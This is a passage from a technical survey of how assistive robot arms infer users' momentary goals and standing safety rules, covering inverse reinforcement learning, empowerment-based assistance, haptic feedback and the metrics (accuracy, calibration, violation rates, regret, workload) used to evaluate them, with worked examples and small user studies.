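Mistaken expectations also affect when people step in to stop a robot. *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020) models a supervisor who intervenes when a robot seems about to hit something. The supervisor judges this by a mental model of how the robot moves, which may be wrong, and adds a safety margin. Scobee's program compares possible mental models, such as different beliefs about how sharply the robot can turn, and picks the one that best explains where the supervisor intervened. The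 team performed better when robots adjusted their behaviour to the inferred model.

The same idea could help with the woman's safety rule. Suppose she wants hot mugs to stay 30 centimetres from her lap and thinks the arm needs 20 centimetres to stop. She therefore presses the stop button when a mug is 50 centimetres away, and a simple learner records a 50-centimetre rule. Once she discovers the arm stops almost at once, she starts pressing at 30. The learner would infer that she has relaxed her rule, although she has only changed her estimate of the arm's stopping distance.

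### Increasing the user's influence instead

Because inferring a reward can fail in many ways, some researchers try to assist people without inferring one. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) has the robot increase the user's empowerment, meaning how much her actions affect what happens later. The paper measures empowerment as the mutual information between her current action and the future state, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that state.

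Suppose she pushes left and right equally often. If left reliably leads to the glass and right to the mug, her influence is 1 bit. If a box blocks the way to the mug and the arm ends up at the glass either way, her influence is zero. The robot can therefore help by moving the box, without knowing which drink she wants.

The method learns from experience to estimate how likely each future state is, with and without knowledge of the human's action. The robot receives a reward when knowing the action greatly changes that estimate, and it is trained on this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The tests used a grid world with movable obstacles and Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant passes ingredients and dishes. The table gives average rewards in three Overcooked kitchen layouts.

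| | Asymmetric advantages | Coordination ring | Cramped room |
|---|---|---|---|
| New empowerment method | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Inferring the reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Earlier empowerment method | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acting at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every layout, but the version that inferred the reward was a weak comparison. In two layouts it did no better than random actions, scoring much worse in the cramped room and about the same in the other. The results therefore show that increased influence can help, but not that it beats competent reward inference. The human player was a program trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The assistant also has to learn by trial and error, which is harder to accept when a real arm is handling a real mug.

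The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, greater influence raises the guaranteed minimum of a noisily rational person's average reward. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all situations. A woman with a rule about hot liquid doesn't fit this assumption, because situations with tea above her lap are never among her goals.

The measure also rewards the robot for keeping dangerous outcomes available. Suppose she uses four joystick movements equally often, and each leads reliably to a different outcome, one of which is tea passing over her lap. Her influence is 2 bits. If a safety filter changes the dangerous movement to give the same result as one of the others, her influence falls to 1.5 bits, although she is better off. A robot that only maximised her influence would score higher without the filter. The paper acknowledges that empowerment may conflict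 with goals that limit a person's other options, but its method includes no safety rules. Such a robot would need her standing safety objectives as separate constraints.

Increasing her influence can also reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help one user can reduce a bystander's influence. An arm that keeps the table clear for the woman might keep moving her carer's things out of reach. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that the original empowerment measures ignore people's limited rationality, whether they attain their goals, and how to weigh several people's interests. It proposes maximising a fair combination of everyone's power over time, and argues from simplified situations that this would encourage an AI system to follow orders and protect people from harm. This aim suits a shared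 home better, but a robot would still need to know that hot tea on the lap counts as harm.

### Letting the user feel the robot's advice

Another approach keeps IRL but limits the damage when it is wrong. In ordinary shared autonomy, the robot changes the user's command before it reaches the arm. With haptic feedback, the robot instead pushes on the joystick, and the arm follows wherever the joystick ends up, so a user who disagrees can push back.

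Scobee makes the joystick behave as if a spring connected it to the recommended position. The force grows with the distance from that position, up to a maximum, and a damping term resists sudden movements. The robot has to recommend a position slightly ahead of time because the person needs time to react. It also considers only positions close to the stick's current position, since a gentle force can't move the person's hand far at once.

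Twelve graduate students aged 20 to 28 used a haptic device to steer a simulated vehicle along an easy and a hard road. They were assisted by a program that had applied inverse reinforcement learning to an expert's drives. In half the trials the program had learned the correct road, and in the other half a version that was too wide in places. Scobee compared haptic feedback with direct correction, which replaced the student's steering with the best direction within 22.5 degrees of it.

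| | Correct road learned | Wrong road learned |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the road | Direct correction better on the hard road | Haptic feedback better on both roads |
| Steering effort | Direct correction better on the easy road | Haptic feedback better on the hard road |
| Students' preference | No significant difference | Haptic feedback, strongly on the hard road |

When the program had learned the wrong road, students also felt significantly more in control with haptic feedback. The comparison somewhat favoured haptic feedback, because the direct correction was always applied in full. A system that lowered α when it was unsure might have done less damage.

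For the woman at the table, the value of this approach depends on how well she can use her hand. Someone with weak muscles may be unable to resist even a gentle force, so the robot is effectively in control. A person who steers by breath has no stick for the robot to push. Haptic feedback also can't enforce a safety rule, because a muscle spasm can overpower the force as easily as a deliberate push can. It suits the choice between the glass and the mug, while a separate filter keeps hot tea away from her lap.

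### Where each failure does the most harm

Most mistakes about momentary goals become obvious within seconds. If the arm heads for the mug and she pushes it towards the glass, the robot can revise its belief. Mistakes are harder to fix when she has no useful correction to make. This happens in the earlier example, where she wants to move the pill box aside but the robot's list of goals doesn't include that. It also happens if she has settled for a poor grip because her first try at a better one went badly, since she doesn't know there is anything to correct.

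An error about a standing safety objective can go unnoticed until it matters. If the robot overestimates her options, it mostly infers false rules, which make the arm slow and sometimes prevent it from doing what she asks. If it underestimates them, or fails to record heat, it can miss a true rule and cause a scald. Her misconceptions about the robot add to this danger, because she won't mention a rule she thinks any robot would follow.

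A wrong value for β, the assumed reliability of a person's choices, matters mainly when the robot stores her safety rule as a penalty. If she has told the robot that hot tea must never cross her lap, it can treat that as a fixed limit and follow it without estimating β.

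## Measuring accuracy and efficiency

Researchers need separate measures for momentary goals and standing safety objectives because a robot can satisfy one while violating the other. For example, a robot could bring a woman tea whenever she wants it but carry every mug over her lap. Researchers also need to measure how much work the robot leaves to its user.

### Scoring guesses about the goal

Top-1 accuracy is how often the goal the robot rates most likely is the true one. Top-3 accuracy is how often the true goal is among the three it rates most likely. Top-3 accuracy is informative with 30 recipes, but with three objects on a table it is always 100 per cent.

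Some studies score one guess per trial, but Ghose and colleagues score the robot's guess at every step. To measure when the robot settles on an answer, they also record the first step at which its top guess is right (the first correct guess) and the last step at which it is wrong (the last incorrect guess). Suppose the woman wants the water, and over ten steps the robot guesses tea, water, tea, tea and then water six times. Its accuracy is 70 per cent, its first correct guess comes at step 2 and its last incorrect guess at step 4. The first correct guess may be luck, since a random choice among three objects is right a third of the time. The last incorrect guess can't be identified until the task is over, so the robot can't use it to decide when to start helping.

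For that decision it relies on its own confidence, which should be calibrated. Of all the guesses to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent should be right. A common measure sorts guesses into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_k / n) · |accuracy_k − confidence_k|,

where n_k of the n guesses fall in group k. A robot that is 90 per cent confident in each of 100 tasks and right in 70 has an error of 20 percentage points. Genua and colleagues report how quickly their system reached 90 per cent confidence, but not how often it was right when it did.

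Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a robot that always gives each of the three objects a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated if the woman wants them equally often, but it is useless. The Brier score penalises both overconfidence and vagueness. It is the sum of the squared differences between each goal's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. A robot that is certain and right scores 0, one that is certain and wrong scores 2, and one that gives equal thirds scores 0.67. After the first push in the joystick example, the robot's beliefs score 0.34 if she wants the water and 0.70 if she wants the tea.

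### Scoring what the robot forbids

A robot can get a standing safety objective wrong in two directions, so it needs two error rates:

violation rate = times it broke the rule / times it could have broken the rule;

false prohibition rate = harmless actions it forbids / all harmless actions.

The violation rate for a rule is the number of violations divided by the number of deliveries to which the rule applied. If the robot breaks the rule about hot liquid twice in 100 deliveries, and only ten of them involved hot liquid, its violation rate is 20 per cent.

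The definition of a violation matters as much. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports no safety-critical collisions in tests of a mobile robot in one man's home. Its supplementary material mentions that the arm and wrist touched his torso because of a control error, without injuring him. Both statements can be true, but the number of violations would not be zero if every unwanted contact counted as one. Researchers should therefore define a violation before the trial begins.

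A single accuracy figure for the rule can be misleading. Suppose the woman's rule forbids 20 out of 200 possible movements. A robot that blocks 19 of them, along with 36 harmless movements, classifies 81.5 per cent of movements correctly, while a robot that blocks nothing allows all 20 forbidden movements but still classifies 90 per cent correctly.

### Distance from the true reward

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward and can measure how far the learned reward is from it. The measure has to ignore some numerical differences, because two rewards can have different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that is zero between equivalent rewards. Researchers can calculate it without training a robot, and it gives an upper bound on the regret of a robot that acts optimally on the learned reward.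 *STARC* (2023) proposed a family of distances whose bounds on regret hold for any pair of policies, not just optimal ones.

The version that Skalse and Abate use has the form

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ · ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖,

where s removes differences that don't affect how the reward ranks policies, then scales the result to a standard size. A distance near 0 means that two rewards rank policies in almost the same order, and a distance near 1 means almost the opposite order. According to Skalse and Abate, almost all rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a robot at 0.5 hasn't learned half of what its user wants. It has probably learned nothing.

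Regret measures the consequences of the error. In the notation of the constraint-learning game,

regret = J(π*, R) − J(π, R),

where R is the true reward, π* the best policy for it and π the robot's policy.

A robot that has learned the wrong reward can still have zero regret on a given delivery. Suppose carrying tea over a person's lap has a true penalty of 100, but the robot has learned a penalty of 3. If a detour around the lap adds 2 units of length, the robot correctly takes it and has no regret. If the detour adds 10 units, the robot carries the tea over the lap instead, and its regret is 100 − 10 = 90. A test that included only the first delivery would miss the error.

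Averaging regret over deliveries can also hide a rare safety violation. If a robot crosses the user's lap on one delivery in 100, with a regret of 90, and has no regret on the rest, its average is 0.9. A robot that never crosses her lap but has a regret of 1 on every delivery averages 1, which is slightly worse.

Conversely, a robot can have the right goal but act unsafely. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to feed, bathe and give drinks to simulated people. In one feeding comparison, their method and a standard reinforcement learning method, TD3, both succeeded every time, but the penalty for pressing too hard on the person was 6.9 for TD3 and 1.2 for their method. The combined score, which also includes task success and preferences, differed by only 6 per cent.

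A robot can also avoid some safety violations by rarely completing its task. When Qin and colleagues averaged results over four kinds of simulated user, one method succeeded in 2.5 per cent of feeding trials and had a high-force penalty of 0.5, while TD3 succeeded in 90 per cent and had a penalty of 12.1. The less successful method did worse than TD3 on spills and other unwanted contact, so which method ranks as safer depends on which of the three scores is used.

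### What the help costs the user

Researchers measure efficiency by counting the questions the robot asks, the demonstrations it needs and the steps it adds to a task. They also measure completion time, computing delay and how much input the user gives. Genua and colleagues calculate joystick input by adding up how far people push the stick on each axis over time.

Step counts don't include delays. A delay of 12 seconds per step adds four minutes to a 20-step task, but the count stays the same. Task times usually exclude preparation. The man in Yang and colleagues' study controlled the robot through sleeves that detected faint muscle signals in his forearms, and training the program to recognise these signals took about 30 minutes a day.

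A robot that asks few questions can also waste a lot of movement. In the earlier example, asking "Is it the water?" cut the robot's chance of fetching the wrong object from 44 to 6 per cent. Suppose it takes 40 seconds to put back a wrong object and fetch the right one, and 5 seconds to ask and answer the question. A silent robot then wastes an average of 17.6 seconds per task, while one that asks spends an average of 7.4 seconds on the question and any mistake. If she needs 20 seconds to answer, asking takes an average of 22.4 seconds and silence is quicker. But she would still have to watch for mistakes and correct them, which may be harder for her than waiting.

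Many researchers measure how hard the work feels with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Systems that need less input don't always get better workload ratings. Genua and colleagues' system needed far less joystick input than the better of its two baselines, but the workload ratings for the two did not differ significantly.

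Measures of time and workload can also favour different methods. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compared three ways for 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis to express preferences about a robot's speed, distance and notifications. The participants watched videos of the robot fetching things in a kitchen. They took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds to fill in a questionnaire and 6 minutes 16 seconds to describe their reactions in their own words, but they rated the description as less mentally and physically demanding.

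In the third method, participants chose between pairs of robot behaviours. There were 153 pairs, but participants had compared only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

With so few participants, one person can change the result. One participant, who had just done the comparisons, was still exhausted when describing their reactions. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for the description than for the questionnaire, but lower when this participant was excluded.

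### Two robots and three kinds of failure

Suppose two robots each do 100 tasks for the woman. Robot A identifies the right goal 95 times, asks no questions and breaks a safety rule four times. Robot B identifies the right goal 88 times, asks two questions per task and breaks no safety rules.

To rank them, someone has to decide how bad each kind of event is. If a wrong goal costs w_g, a question w_q and a violation w_v, the totals are

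A: 5 · w_g + 4 · w_v;

B: 12 · w_g + 200 · w_q.

| Cost of a wrong goal | Cost of a question | Cost of a violation | Total for A | Total for B | Better robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 90 | 320 | A |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 450 | 320 | B |
| 10 | 3 | 100 | 450 | 720 | A |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 4,050 | 720 | B |

The first row might suit a rule that protects a tablecloth, and the last a rule that prevents burns. Someone who finds speech difficult might triple the weight on each question, which reverses the ranking in the second row. Researchers who publish only a weighted total choose the weights for the user, who could apply her own if they published the separate counts.

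Weighted scores are unsuitable if the rule is a constraint. If the limit is one violation per thousand deliveries, a robot must meet it before accuracy and the number of questions count. Robot A almost certainly exceeds the limit, since four violations in 100 tasks would be extremely unlikely at that rate. Robot B's results are not enough to show that it meets the limit.

### How little a clean record proves

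If B's true violation rate is p, its chance of completing 100 independent trials without a violation is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

Although B had no violations, its true violation rate could still be almost 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For n trials without a violation, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take 2,995 trials without a violation, or more than two years at four hot drinks a day.

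The difference between the robots is also less certain than it looks. If they were equally safe and had four violations in their 200 combined trials, all four would be A's by chance 6 per cent of the time.

Only trials in which the robot could have broken the rule count towards the limit. If 20 of B's 100 tasks involved hot liquid, its record is consistent with a violation rate of up to 14 per cent in those tasks. The trials must also be independent and resemble later use. A hundred deliveries with the same white mug are weak evidence of how the robot will handle a shiny one that the camera can't see properly. Rehearsals with cold water can safely test the arm's movement many times, but they don't test whether the robot recognises that a drink is hot.

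### Finding out what the person really wanted

All the accuracy measures compare the robot's inference with the true objective, which researchers can't observe directly. One solution is to assign the objective. Genua and colleagues set the order in which participants picked up the items, so they always knew the true goal. But people with assigned goals have little reason to change their minds, and someone told to protect an imaginary lap loses nothing if the robot crosses it.

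Another solution is to write a program that plays the user. Ghose and colleagues' simulated cooks never made mistakes, so any extra step was caused by the robot. With a scripted user, researchers can run hundreds of trials and calculate regret exactly. However, if the script chooses actions by the same noisily rational formula that the robot uses to interpret them, the test shows only how well the inference works when its main assumption is true.

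Researchers can also question participants directly. In Ghose and colleagues' three trials with a real arm, participants named their recipe at the end and marked the robot's unhelpful steps. Shankar and colleagues turned each participant's comments into rules for the robot, then asked that participant whether the rules suited them. Three occupational therapists separately judged whether the rules were safe and matched the comments. Nobody tested the finished rules on a moving robot, so the ratings measure agreement with a description of the robot's behaviour.

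Self-report can fail to reveal gaps in a robot's list of standing safety objectives. If the woman forgets to mention soup during set-up, she may forget it again when researchers ask for her complete list of rules. The robot's list would then match hers perfectly, though both would be incomplete. Researchers could test the list better by showing her situations that the robot never asked about, such as a video of soup passing over someone's lap, and asking whether she would accept them.

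### Five thousand answers

In Assistive Gym, the simulator with adjustable preferences, the true objective is written into the program. Two studies from late 2024 used this simulator. In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, the simulated users were neutral, cautious or impatient, and each type gave different weights to six factors, including speed, force and spilled food. A script produced the 5,000 answers per task and user type mentioned earlier, 45,000 in all, by comparing pairs of robot movements.

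Shankar and colleagues' participants compared videos of a robot working in a kitchen, and at their pace 5,000 comparisons would take 61 hours. Shorter clips might be quicker to judge, but even at five seconds per comparison, one task would require about seven hours. The 5,000 figure is the amount of data the method received and doesn't measure how many questions a person would be willing to answer. An earlier method tested against it had originally used 50,000 questions. The eight people who later tried the new method on a real feeding arm answered 200 questions each, 190 of them about videos.

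The simulated results are also limited because the researchers measured personalisation with the reward model they had trained on the script's answers, rather than with the weights behind those answers, which they knew. If the model had learned the cautious user's preferences incorrectly, a robot could have scored well without matching them. In the trial with real people, one rival method made the robot seem more personalised than before training but did not make people significantly more satisfied. The researchers suggest that its mistakes, such as stopping the spoon too far from the mouth, cancelled out the benefit.

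Qin and colleagues' robot asked no questions. It estimated the simulated person's weights from their interactions while both were learning the task. The number of questions is an incomplete measure of this method's efficiency, because a real person would have to sit through every training attempt, including those in which the robot pressed too hard.

### Who takes part, and for how long

Many of the experiments described in earlier sections tested students or other young adults, usually without disabilities and in a single session. Their results can't show how well a method works when fatigue builds up over a day or an input device works less well in the evening. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) reports a similar bias towards laboratories in research on feeding robots, and describes a five-day deployment at home with two community researchers.

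Over 12 days, Yang and colleagues studied a 39-year-old man who had no movement or sensation below a spinal injury in his neck. They spent the first five days adapting the system to him. Over the next seven, the time he needed to fetch a cup and drink from it without assistance fell by about 33 seconds a day, so a single session would have measured only his performance as a beginner.

This learning also complicates the comparison with shared autonomy, because the researchers introduced help with aligning the arm on the fourth of those seven days and help with moving between rooms on the sixth. Fetching a drink from the kitchen took 738 seconds in the one unassisted trial and an average of 517 in two assisted ones. Some of that difference could come from practice. He also made the assistance more effective himself by learning to work around the robot's weaknesses, for instance by asking for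 the "cup with lid" instead of the "cup".

Other recent home studies are also small. *Beyond Cybathlon* includes a case study of one operator with limited mobility, who needed a short time to get used to the objects before most tasks. The last phase of *WAFFLE* (2025), a study of when a feeding robot should offer the next bite, involved two people with motor impairments. In an earlier phase, participants opened their mouths in anticipation and accidentally made the robot stop. The researchers therefore had it complete the movement once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. That prevents accidental stops but also removes a way to stop the robot at the last moment, so the number of completed bites can't be the only measure of success.

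Carers sometimes take part in studies in place of the people who receive care. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), people who care for older adults teach a pair of robot arms over three visits. The study measures how closely the teacher's prediction of the robot's performance matches what the robot does, a useful measure that most studies lack. A carer's success at teaching the robot would not show whether the person receiving care could also teach it, or would want the same rules.

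Even a study with disabled participants may leave out those who are hardest to help. Shankar and colleagues' participants could all speak or type, and most were comfortable with technology. Their comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, so an average user would represent few of them well. Average safety figures can also misrepresent individuals. If nine users have a violation rate of 1 per cent and the tenth has a rate of 20 per cent, the average is 2.9 per cent, far below the rate the tenth user needs to know.

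| Metric | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 and top-3 accuracy | How often the robot identifies the goal | Whether it acts safely |
| First correct and last incorrect guess | When it finds the goal and stops changing its mind | Whether an early guess was luck |
| Calibration | Whether its confidence is justified | Whether it can tell the goals apart |
| Violation rate | How often it breaks a rule | Severity, and dangers the trials didn't include |
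| False prohibition rate | How much harmless activity it prevents | Dangers it allows |
| Distance between rewards | How differently the learned and true rewards rank behaviour | Which particular error matters to the user |
| Regret | What acting on the wrong objective costs | Errors that the tested tasks don't expose |
| Questions and demonstrations | How often the robot asks for information | How hard each one is to provide |
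| User input | How much the person steers | Fatigue, and the effort of watching |
| Completion time and extra steps | Delay and wasted work | Preparation, and risks taken to save time |
| Computing delay | How long the user waits for the robot to respond | Whether the response is right |
| NASA-TLX | How demanding the work feels | Actual safety, and effects of long-term use |
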